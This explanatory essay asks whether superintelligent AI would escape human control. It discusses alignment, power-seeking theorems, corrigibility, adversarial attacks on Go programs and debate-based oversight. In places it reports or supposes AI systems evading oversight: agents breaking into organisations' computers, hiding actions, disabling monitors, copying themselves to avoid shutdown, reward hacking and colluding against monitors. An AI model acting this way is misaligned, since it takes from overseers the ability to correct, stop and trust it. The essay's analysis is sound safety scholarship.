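# Would AI systems more intelligent than people escape human control, and is that a near-term concern?

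## What would it mean for an AI system to exceed human control, comprehension and alignment?

Researchers have asked since the early years of computing whether people could keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Many fear that such a machine would pursue aims its makers never intended and reason in ways they could not follow, and that its makers could not stop it. Others answer that no such machine exists, and that the pressing danger is that companies and public bodies let existing systems make decisions for which nobody is then accountable.

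In September 2026 the argument reached a mass audience. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quoted Hubinger's personal estimate, a chance above 10% that AI kills all humans within the next decade, and his admission that Anthropic had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that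 the more senior employees are generally the more worried ones, as TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* recounts. That weekend Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies gave more time to safeguards. (The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, which carries Amodei's warning, credits the 10% estimate to Coxon, but the figure is Hubinger's.)

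Coxon and Hubinger both claimed less than the headlines suggested. Coxon told the news site Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but feared what the pressure to win would do later, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Hubinger wrote in a follow-up post, which appears in HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, that the risk from present models was low. He worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors.

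Critics answered within days, with different complaints. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), saw the warnings as a way of telling investors that the product is supremely important. The science writer Philip Ball thought Coxon and Hubinger sincere but the 10% figure arbitrary. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he called for urgent laws against fraud, deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse, and cited the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who thinks talk of extinction may work as a smokescreen whether or not anyone means it to. Albergotti, in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (2026), worried that people who believe the warnings blindly will miss economic and social upheaval. Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us*, thought the sensible worries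 for now were cybersecurity, privacy, and AI's effects on human agency and thought.

The charge of salesmanship against Coxon is weak, because he left Anthropic after four months and its stock vests after six, so he gave up his equity. But he could be sincere and still be wrong. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted Coxon's testimony as good evidence of what people inside these companies believe, but doubted that skill at building models gives anyone special knowledge of how a civilisation might fall. The critics also have a fair point about the number, since Hubinger's post gave no calculation.

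The fear predates the AI companies, so it did not begin as their marketing. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and less than a decade later the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might be unable to stop machines from pursuing their own objectives. In 1965 I. J. Good, another mathematician, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing better machines. All three were reasoning about machines that nobody could yet build or examine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that a superintelligent system could be dangerous with almost any final goal. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear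 war.

### What counts as superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of such systems, describes superintelligence in nearly the same words in a petition, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

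The definition depends on both the breadth of a system's abilities and the margin by which they exceed people's. A chess program that beats every living player but cannot book a train ticket lacks the breadth. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loose term for AI that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual work. A system that could do the jobs of a competent accountant, programmer and paralegal would be a candidate for AGI, but better accountants, programmers and lawyers could still check its work. If a system surpassed the best human experts, there would be no more skilled person to check its work.

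Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who studies AI, set a higher bar than the petition when he described to CBS News one AI, or a cluster of them, smarter than all eight billion people together. Governments, laboratories and armies do things that no single member could do, so a system that outdoes any one person has not necessarily outdone an organised society.

Present systems fit none of these descriptions neatly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls their abilities "jagged". Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, a level few people reach, and could answer expert-level science questions. But they had trouble counting the objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long pieces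 of work. The report, published in February, also covered agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions with tools over many steps with little human input. It said they could reliably finish programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. That figure became outdated especially quickly. By July, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into the computers of real organisations, which suggests that they don't lose track of every long task. These uneven abilities gave some support to both sides of the debate in September. According to Olson, the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia now call the software smarter than humans, while the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told CBS News that it was "nowhere near" people's general capabilities.

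### Control, comprehension and alignment

People use "control" for several things that can fail separately.

Control, in the strict sense, is people's ability to direct, correct, constrain and stop a system. Comprehension is their ability to understand what a system does, and why, well enough to judge or predict its behavior. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues the aims its developers or users intend.

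An AI system can exceed human comprehension while remaining under human control and fairly well aligned. For example, bank staff can tighten, loosen or switch off the software that screens card payments for fraud, and it catches thieves, as they want it to. But there may be nobody at the bank who can explain why it blocked one customer's hotel bill in Lisbon.

A system can also be misaligned even when people understand and control it. Suppose a shop's reordering program follows a single rule, never let a shelf run empty, so any employee can predict what it will do. Every Friday it orders too much milk, and every Monday the staff pour some away. The staff understand the program and the manager can turn it off, but it has the wrong aim because the owner wanted healthy profits and the programmer programmed it to keep the shelves full.

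A system can also be outside human control even when it is aligned and understood. For example, a smoke detector might alert the fire station directly and have no cancel button. It serves the household's own aim and everyone knows how it works, but if somebody burns the toast, nobody in the house can cancel the alert and the fire engines still come.

In each of these cases the failure does little harm, partly because what still works makes up for it. The manager who can read the reordering rule can see that it is wrong and change it. The fear about superintelligence is that control, comprehension and alignment would all fail together: people could not follow the system's reasoning, so they would not notice a wrong aim until they could no longer correct it.

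Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, which can make them somewhat easier to understand. During one evaluation, for example, OpenAI's o3 model wrote that its task might be a test of alignment. It is harder to establish whether such text reliably shows why a model acts as it does.

Misalignment doesn't require malice. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A related failure is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture, as a pupil might by memorising the answer sheet.

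The definition of alignment also leaves open whose aims count, so a system can do exactly what its developer wants and still be a disaster for everyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a post quoted by CBS News that even success would produce superintelligences obedient to "a tiny handful of people".

Oversight means that people, or tools they trust, check a system's work and intervene when it goes wrong. This requires comprehension to check the work and control to intervene. An overseer who can stop a system but cannot tell good work from bad will not know when to stop it.

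### Active and passive loss of control

Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for severe cases, in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They distinguish active from passive loss of control.

In active loss of control, an AI system evades or opposes human oversight. It might hide its actions, disable a monitor or copy itself to another computer before anyone can shut it down. Bengio and colleagues think this can become severe only if the system has the abilities to do such things, tends to use them against its overseers, and has been deployed where it has the chance. An agent with permission to rent cloud computers and run its own code has many more chances than a chatbot that answers questions about parcel deliveries.

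An AI system that evades oversight for a while has not yet escaped control in this severe sense. Ball reports that Mitchell made this point about OpenAI's July break-in, noting that the operators could have switched the agents off at any time if they had been paying attention. That is true and matters for how alarmed people should be, but an off switch only helps if the operators know they need to use it.

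Passive loss of control occurs when people hand over so many decisions and tasks to AI systems that they can no longer effectively oversee or reverse those decisions, even though the systems do not resist. Each act of delegation may be reasonable on its own, but two human tendencies make delegation hard to reverse. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. The other is loss of practice. Bengio and colleagues also cite a clinical study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. A hospital in that position can still turn the software off, but it cannot immediately restore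 the lost skill.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and redefines "control" as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, whether or not one commands any particular machine. In its example, a farmer who cannot cook stays hungry despite a fine harvest. Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and systems far below superintelligence can already cause that loss. The definition explains well why passive loss is a loss, but it is broad. A flood or a strike also stops people from achieving their goals, so the definition does little to identify what is special about AI. The narrower sense, control over the system itself, keeps the focus on that question.

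Accountability is separate from control and comprehension. It requires an identifiable person or body to explain a decision, face challenges to it and bear the consequences. For example, a letting agency might screen tenants with a simple scoring program. The agent can see how the program calculates a score and can overrule it. But when a rejected applicant asks why, the agent blames the program, its vendor blames the landlord's settings, and the landlord says he leaves such things to the agent. The agent both controls and understands the program, but nobody takes responsibility for the decision. This can happen with software that has no intelligence at all. Conversely, a court might hold a company fully responsible for a system it had no power to stop.

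### Three questions

The two camps disagree less about present systems than their headlines suggest. Hubinger calls the current risk low. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is one of the best-known voices for caution. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* reports that he stressed to the news agency AFP that existential fears do not concern today's AI, and that he thinks human misuse is the greater risk over the next year or two. Marcus scorns the extinction story but expects that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually.

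They disagree on three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. The first is whether people would lose control of a system far more intelligent than they are, or whether the argument for that conclusion skips a step. The second is how soon this could matter, since a sound argument about machines a century away would call for different action from one about machines due in five years. The third is how the danger compares with harm already happening, and that comparison should distinguish between kinds of harm. Fraud and deepfakes, both on Ball's list, are mostly cases of people using a tool for bad ends. When a program that sorts job applications discriminates against minorities, people have delegated a decision to it, and the question of who is responsible for that decision arises as soon as the first applicant is rejected.

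## Why would greater intelligence defeat human control?

The argument that people would lose control of a superintelligence starts from what a very capable planner would do in pursuit of an ordinary goal. Writers word it differently, but most versions come down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers can build AI systems far more capable than people.
2. Such systems will pursue goals, which means that they will select actions because those actions bring about some outcome.
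3. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps its options open, has plenty of resources and stays switched on.
4. When a more capable planner and a less capable one come into conflict, the more capable one wins.
5. Therefore people will lose control of such systems unless the systems have the right goals.

Some of the premises have stronger support than others. Researchers have mathematically proved something close to the third in a simplified setting, but they have mostly analogies for the fourth.

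### Systems that pursue goals

The first premise is only that such systems are possible, not that they will arrive by a certain date. Anthony Aguirre (2023) argued in *Keep the Future Human* that human intelligence is not an upper limit, because digital systems could run hundreds of times faster than people, hold far more in mind at once, and form larger and more effective groups. Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, so he is not a neutral judge of the danger, but few people dispute this point.

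Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith hold that even artificial general intelligence is impossible. The philosopher Adam Bales weighs their case in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* and concludes that nobody understands general intelligence well enough to be confident either way. He also notes that the argument doesn't require one system that is good at everything, because several cooperating systems, each better than people in a different domain, might be enough.

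The second premise is more disputed. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy, that the case for alarm assumes machines that have their own motives and are nearly omnipotent. The argument needs much less than a machine that wakes up and resents its makers, although his objection about motives is fair against popular versions that assume one. A chess program can be expected to take an undefended queen even though it doesn't want to win in any sense that a person would recognise.

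Bales gives two reasons to expect future systems to have goals in this thin sense. Developers may build them that way on purpose, because it is useful to give a system a goal and let it work out the steps. Training may also produce such goals without anyone intending it. Some philosophers object that nothing can have goals unless it "gives a damn", which in their view requires a body and a place in a social world. Bales thinks this objection should shift people's views somewhat but doubts that it is decisive, because a system that cares about nothing might still choose its actions based on their results.

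So the objection about motives becomes one about degree. An agent that spends an afternoon trimming a company's cloud bill and then stops has a goal, but a harmless one. The argument depends on AI systems having goals that last and extend well beyond the assigned task. Only experiments can settle whether training produces such goals.

### The same means for different ends

The third premise rests on two claims that Bostrom made in a 2012 paper and then in *Superintelligence*. One is his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. In his best-known example, a superintelligence has the final goal of making paperclips. Its intelligence makes it better at achieving that goal but gives it no reason to adopt a more worthwhile one.

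His second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that very different final goals call for many of the same means. Suppose one system has to cure a disease, another has to win a lawsuit and a third has to make paperclips. All three will do better if they have more money and computing power, and if nobody changes their goals or turns them off before they finish. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine assigned to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Given that goal, it might reasonably turn the whole planet, including the people on it, into computers to work on the proof.

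*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), co-written by Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, applied the same reasoning to the off switch. If people tried to deactivate or repurpose a capable system in the middle of its task, it "would rationally avoid these changes". The system would not need a survival instinct to do this, because being switched off would prevent it from finishing the task.

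One objection to orthogonality is that a system clever enough to seize power would also be clever enough to reflect on moral reasons, and would come to care about people. Bales lists this among several possibilities that he sets aside without refuting. The usual reply is that understanding what people value is different from valuing it. Successful swindlers, for example, understand their victims very well. This reply is good, but it defends only the modest thesis that a brilliant system with a terrible goal is possible. How likely developers are to produce one is a separate question, and Bales also allows that even imperfect control over a system's goals might be enough to instil a minimal respect for people.

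### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Convergence was an informal argument until *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalized a version of it mathematically. The researchers presented the finished work at a leading machine learning conference in 2021. Critics had complained that talk of power-hungry machines merely projected human instincts onto software. Turner and colleagues wanted to know whether a tendency to seek power would appear in a model without those instincts.

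The setting is the Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that yields the most reward possible, with later rewards counting for less according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1.

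Turner and colleagues took power to mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measured it like this:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here *s* is the agent's starting state, *R* is a reward function drawn at random from a distribution *D*, and *V\** is the most reward an agent could collect from that state. The formula subtracts *R(s)* because the agent did not choose its starting state. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent's power is therefore how well it could do, on average, across the goals it might be given.

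Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end gets that one state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the one it prefers gets the higher of the two rewards, which averages 2/3. With nine states to choose from, the average rises to 9/10, so options are worth having whatever the goal turns out to be.

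Suppose one of an agent's actions leads to shutdown, and another leads to a state from which it can reach any of three lasting outcomes. If four different rewards are assigned to shutdown and the three outcomes in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a quarter of the assignments. In the rest, avoiding shutdown maximizes the agent's long-run average reward. The main theorem, proved by Turner and colleagues, generalizes this result. If one action leads to a set of options that contains a copy of what another action leads to, plus something extra, then the action with more options is optimal for most reward functions. Many environments in which somebody can shut an agent down or destroy it have this structure.

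The proof answers the charge of anthropomorphism, since nothing in its model resembles an instinct. But it is far from a forecast, and the paper explicitly makes no claims about when large-scale power-seeking could become plausible. The theorem shows that most possible reward functions favor staying on, but developers choose the one they train with, so it doesn't follow that their choice probably favors staying on too. Similarly, most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but most sentences people write are not.

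The theorem also describes optimal policies, and no real system behaves optimally in the open world. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends some of the results to policies that fall short of the optimum by a bounded amount, but a trained neural network is not guaranteed to be even nearly optimal.

The most important limit here is that an agent in such a model need not have rivals, so it can keep its options open without anyone losing anything. The conclusion that a machine would escape human control requires a conflict with people that the machine wins.

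### Would the more capable side win?

An AI system could have something to gain from seizing power and still have good reason not to try. Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* treats a takeover attempt as a rational choice. A system chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to takeover, and only if it thinks the plan has a realistic chance of success. The fourth premise therefore matters in two ways. Greater capability would help a system win a conflict, and for that reason would also make starting one more attractive.

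Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) contains one of the boldest versions of the premise, that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones. Aguirre has since tried to show in detail why that would be so, in his essay *Control Inversion* (2025). He begins with what meaningful human control would take. People would have to be able to do five things:

- understand the system
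- change its goals
- set boundaries on its behavior
- override its decisions
- shut it down in an emergency

The list folds comprehension into control. A superintelligence that people could switch off but could not follow would already fail it.

Aguirre then gives three arguments that people could not meet these requirements. First, control is adversarial. It sets people against a system that is faster and more strategic than they are, so they should expect to lose no matter what restrictions they start with. Second, even a perfectly aligned system would think so much faster and more deeply than its overseers that their control would become impossible or meaningless. Third, even workable controls would tend to erode, because companies and countries are racing each other, delegating to AI saves money, and systems might spread on their own.

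He illustrates the second argument with a chief executive who lives at one fiftieth the speed of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, nearly seventeen days pass at the office. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 435* that well-meaning employees find ways to work around her because the firm cannot stop whenever she is asleep. Clark called this "quite persuasive".

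The analogy is persuasive, but the slow executive has more power than it suggests. She could order the company to stop work every night, or to put large contracts on hold until she had read them. Shareholders, who meet once a year, manage with similar arrangements. The nightly pause is unrealistic because a rival firm without a slow boss would take all the customers. So the analogy depends heavily on Aguirre's point about competition, and governments can change how firms compete, at least in principle. Aguirre also grants that people might keep control of a superintelligence if developers built it from formally verified parts, meaning software with a mathematical proof of how it behaves, and expanded its abilities gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of how the industry works now.

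#### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think arguments like Aguirre's overlook the difference between capability and power. A program may be able to design a better electricity grid than any engineer, but it has no power over the grid until someone connects it. They would therefore put much of the work of safety into the institutions, incentives and regulation that determine what a system is allowed to control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a normal technology, like electricity and the internet, and as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of" without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

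They are right that the step exists, and the premise that the smarter planner wins leaves it out. It is harder to know whether people will hold back at that step. An agent without passwords, money or permission to run code is safe but not very useful, so customers grant it those things. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, predicts that profit and the rivalry between the United States and China will push AI past the obstacles that usually slow a new technology down. Agents can also gain access that nobody gave them, as OpenAI's agents did in their July break-in. Another critic writes in *AI is not normal technology* that the idea of AI as merely a new tool, controllable without technical breakthroughs, is "deeply wrong", but he concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct.

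Andrew Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, points out that AI systems are physically limited by their need for electricity and chips, which people supply. This is also relevant to Mueller's complaint about omnipotence. Making an advanced chip requires purified chemicals, machines the size of a bus and thousands of skilled workers. If a system got rid of people tomorrow, something it depended on would break, perhaps within weeks, and there would be nobody to repair it.

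This is a very strong objection to the idea that anything like today's systems could suddenly take over. It is weaker as a general assurance, because a planner that understood its dependence on people would keep them cooperative for as long as it needed them. People can also come to depend on AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. If a hospital network or a payments system cannot run without its AI, people will still control the electricity but hesitate to cut it.

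#### Clever people and slow institutions

Societies already control people who are cleverer than their overseers. Hospital boards with no medical training supervise surgeons, and elected politicians who could not plan a military campaign give orders to generals. They do this through audits, second opinions, budgets, licences and the threat of dismissal, and they rarely need to match the expert's skill. This is one of the better objections to the fourth premise because it rests on long experience.

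The reply is that these arrangements rely on facts about people. A surgeon works at roughly the same speed as the board and can't make ten thousand copies of herself. She has a reputation to lose and can go to prison. Above all, the board can ask another surgeon, who is about as good as she is and has no special reason to lie for her. Overseers could similarly have AI systems check one another, but this works only as long as the systems don't collude. Bales leaves it open whether AI systems would have better ways of cooperating with each other than with people. Researchers can measure how often a weaker overseer catches a stronger system, and those measurements should count for more than the comparison with a surgeon.

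Conflict between unequal parties doesn't always end in conquest. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on game theory and evolutionary biology to argue that powerful agents also settle into arrangements other than subjugation and eradication. Countries, for example, trade with neighbours they could invade. But these arrangements arise among *mutually* powerful agents, where each side can hurt the other or has something to offer it. Whether people and a superintelligence would reach one depends on how much more powerful the system is, and on whether people still had anything it couldn't more easily provide for itself.

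Bales adds that even if AI systems do acquire great power, someone still has to show that people would lose theirs. He distinguishes three kinds of loss. Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over what people do. Incapacitation means that people can no longer get food and shelter or build decent lives. Disenfranchisement means that humanity has no influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A system could grow very rich without causing all three, just as a wealthy neighbour need not stop anyone from having a good life. Bales concludes that AI systems that gain power could disempower people in several ways. But the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and he considers the case that they will still speculative. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act against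 the risk.

#### What happened with the Go programs

In the board game Go, less capable players have beaten a more capable one. By 2022 the best Go programs had been stronger than any human for years. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to find ways of beating KataGo, one of the strongest. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, by tricking KataGo into blunders rather than by playing Go well. In the best-known trick, KataGo builds a large ring of stones, and the attacker slowly surrounds the ring while KataGo fails to detect the danger.

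The trick also worked on other superhuman programs that the attacker had never trained against. Human experts could learn it and consistently beat such programs without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted even after KataGo trained on examples of the attack.

Two years later, some of the same researchers tried to repair it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training the program on positions that people had constructed to contain the trap, repeatedly training attacker and defender against each other, and replacing the program's network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring.

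These results refute the simplest form of the fourth premise, since a system can be far better than people on average and still lose to them every time in a certain kind of position. They are less reassuring about superintelligence. People found the weakness by training a second program against a fixed copy of KataGo, not by watching KataGo play. The copy could not adapt between games, and the attacker could lose any number of games without consequence. KataGo also could do nothing except play moves on the board. Overseers who hoped to exploit a similar blind spot in a superintelligence would need to find it in advance, and it would work only if the system had not already found and fixed it.

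The example also weakens the optimists' case. If AI monitors have blind spots of this kind, a system they monitor might learn to exploit them. The three defences failed even though Go is a narrow game with perfect information and exact rules, which should make it one of the easier places to build a robust program.

### Could people make sure of the goals first?

The argument's conclusion is that people lose control unless the system has the right goals. An obvious response is to check its goals before turning it on.

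In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argued that no general check is possible. The paper appeared in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2021, and news coverage often treated it as a proof that nobody could control a superintelligence. The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem, which showed that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

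The argument starts by assuming a perfect harm checker, which could always determine correctly whether a given program would harm people on a given input. For any program T, someone could write a second program that runs T, sealed off so that T itself can do no damage, and then does something harmful once T has finished. This second program harms people exactly when T stops, so checking it for harm would reveal whether T stops. Turing proved that nothing can determine this for every T, so the perfect harm checker cannot exist.

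The proof is sound, but it establishes much less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no single procedure can determine whether every possible program is safe, which leaves open what people can prove about a particular program. Similarly, no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will crash, yet engineers prove that specific programs won't, because they write those programs with the proof in mind. The reasoning doesn't depend on intelligence, so it applies as much to spreadsheet macros as to a superintelligence. An imperfect checker could also be useful. It might return "safe", "dangerous" or "don't know", and people could refuse to run any program not marked "safe".

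Alfonseca and colleagues also made assumptions that favor their result. They supposed that a superintelligence would contain a program able to run every possible program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and that strict containment requires simulating all of this in advance. Much of ordinary control, such as running a prison, doesn't depend on predicting everything that people will do.

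The proof still matters in practice because nobody designs large neural networks to be verifiable. A checker that passed only what it could verify would probably reject every leading AI system in use. *Control Inversion* similarly concedes that a provable approach exists but developers are not using it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that testing cannot be enough to keep AI systems under control. They say that companies grow these systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behavior looks right, but nobody chooses or inspects the goals that result. Those goals may produce the right behavior in tests but conflict with what people want once the system has options it never had in training.

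In most engineering, people can learn from accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence takes away this chance. In their view, humanity can survive mistakes while a system is too weak to defeat it, but would not survive a serious mistake once the system is strong enough. All the testing happens before that point, and the result has to hold the first time after it. They compare this with launching a space probe, which engineers can test however they like on the ground but cannot reach after launch.

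Other safety researchers mostly accept that such a line exists but disagree about how much people can learn before reaching it. Paul Christiano, who led early alignment research at OpenAI, agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he rejects the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments, and has accused Yudkowsky of conflating the two claims. If systems at about the human level exist for several years before far more capable ones, researchers will have time to study them and use them for safety research.

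Yudkowsky answers that even if AI improves slowly, there is still a point at which it becomes able to defeat human control. Someone who raises a dragon inside a city may have years of experience with the baby, but has only one chance to find out whether those lessons hold for an animal that can burn the city down. He supposes, for illustration, that two dozen things change at that point, that earlier systems give warning of twelve, and that clever researchers foresee six more, which leaves six that nobody anticipated.

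But the numbers are invented, and a new situation does not by itself make failure likely. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, though nobody tested it there. Gaining the ability to defeat human control would be a different kind of change if a system had behaved well *because* it could not yet win. Its good conduct under test would then be very weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards, however many tests it passed. If systems do not conceal their aims in this way, the case for "no second try" is much weaker, and people can solve many of the problems by ordinary trial and error. So the dispute depends on whether trained systems conceal their aims, which neither side can derive from first principles.

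People may also be able to keep control of an AI system without giving it a complete set of good goals. One proposal is corrigibility, which requires the system to follow its overseer's instructions without improperly influencing the overseer. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formally defines one variant, "shutdown instructability", and proves that an agent that satisfies it will shut down when it should, preserve people's autonomy and avoid harming its user. People could still stop such a system and try again even if it were wrong about much else.

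This is the most hopeful reply to the argument, because it requires an AI system only to accept shutdown, not to have perfect values. Training a system to do so may be hard because, as the third premise states, being shut down would interfere with most goals. Carey and Everitt's definition gives engineers a precise target, but they would still have to train a system that meets it and find out whether a system that accepts shutdown in a test would also accept it when it had the power to refuse.

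## Can people check the work of a system more capable than they are?

A hospital board can supervise a surgeon partly because judging an operation takes less skill than performing one. If the same holds for AI, people could keep control of a more capable system by checking its work. Scalable oversight is the problem of how a person or a less capable AI system can supervise a more capable one, and keep doing so as it improves.

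### When checking is easier than doing

A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute or two by looking for repeated digits. A lot of useful work is also easier to check than to do. A shopkeeper who can't repair her till can still see whether it adds up correctly after a repair.

How easily people can check a system's work depends on what it claims. Suppose a delivery company wants a route through forty towns that is shorter than 900 kilometres. If the system proposes one, a clerk can add up the distances. If it replies that no such route exists, the clerk could not check every route one by one in a lifetime. Claims that something is absent, such as the claim that a program has no security flaws, often have this problem. Other claims are hard to check because the evidence comes too late. A pension fund may wait thirty years to learn whether its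 investment plan was any good.

AI models, too, are often better at checking work than at doing it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, gave several models programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The models solved 60% to 74% of them, but correctly judged whether a proposed answer was right 76% to 91% of the time. A model that approved every answer would have scored about the same as its solve rate, so the difference reflects real checking. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, cite work by Sinha and colleagues in which language models often failed to refute subtly wrong programs even when they could write correct ones.

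*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) argues that how far a person can rely on a check depends on how often the check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out wrongly. If the first rate is 10% and the second is 5%, a false claim survives one round of checking at most 15% of the time, and three independent rounds at most about 0.3% of the time. But if the person misunderstands the subject in the same way each time, three rounds are hardly better than one.

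### Debate between models

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that AI systems should do most of the checking. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model judges which is right. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one.

Chess shows why debate could work. A beginner can't search millions of continuations to find out whether White can force a win from some position, but she can ask two perfect players to play it out and see whether White wins. She follows only one line of play, and she can trust the result because both players had every reason to choose their best moves. In a debate, each model would likewise attack the weakest step in the other's case until the dispute came down to a claim the judge could check.

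*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the mathematical result behind the proposal. If the debaters play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time (roughly, a practical number of steps) can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a practical amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe this class includes many problems whose answers the judge could not check alone. But real debaters don't play optimally, and judges make mistakes even on the last step.

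Early experiments with human judges were encouraging when the debaters knew something the judge didn't. Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023, and Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, asked judges questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Judges were more accurate with debate than with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues also found that debaters trained or selected to be more persuasive made judges more accurate. Stronger advisers made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often.

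This success was probably due in part to the hidden text, because a debater could point the judge to the decisive passage. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton found that debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly when the judge could already see all the evidence. Someone overseeing a superintelligence might well have all the evidence but be unable to follow it, which is closer to Kenton's case than to Khan's.

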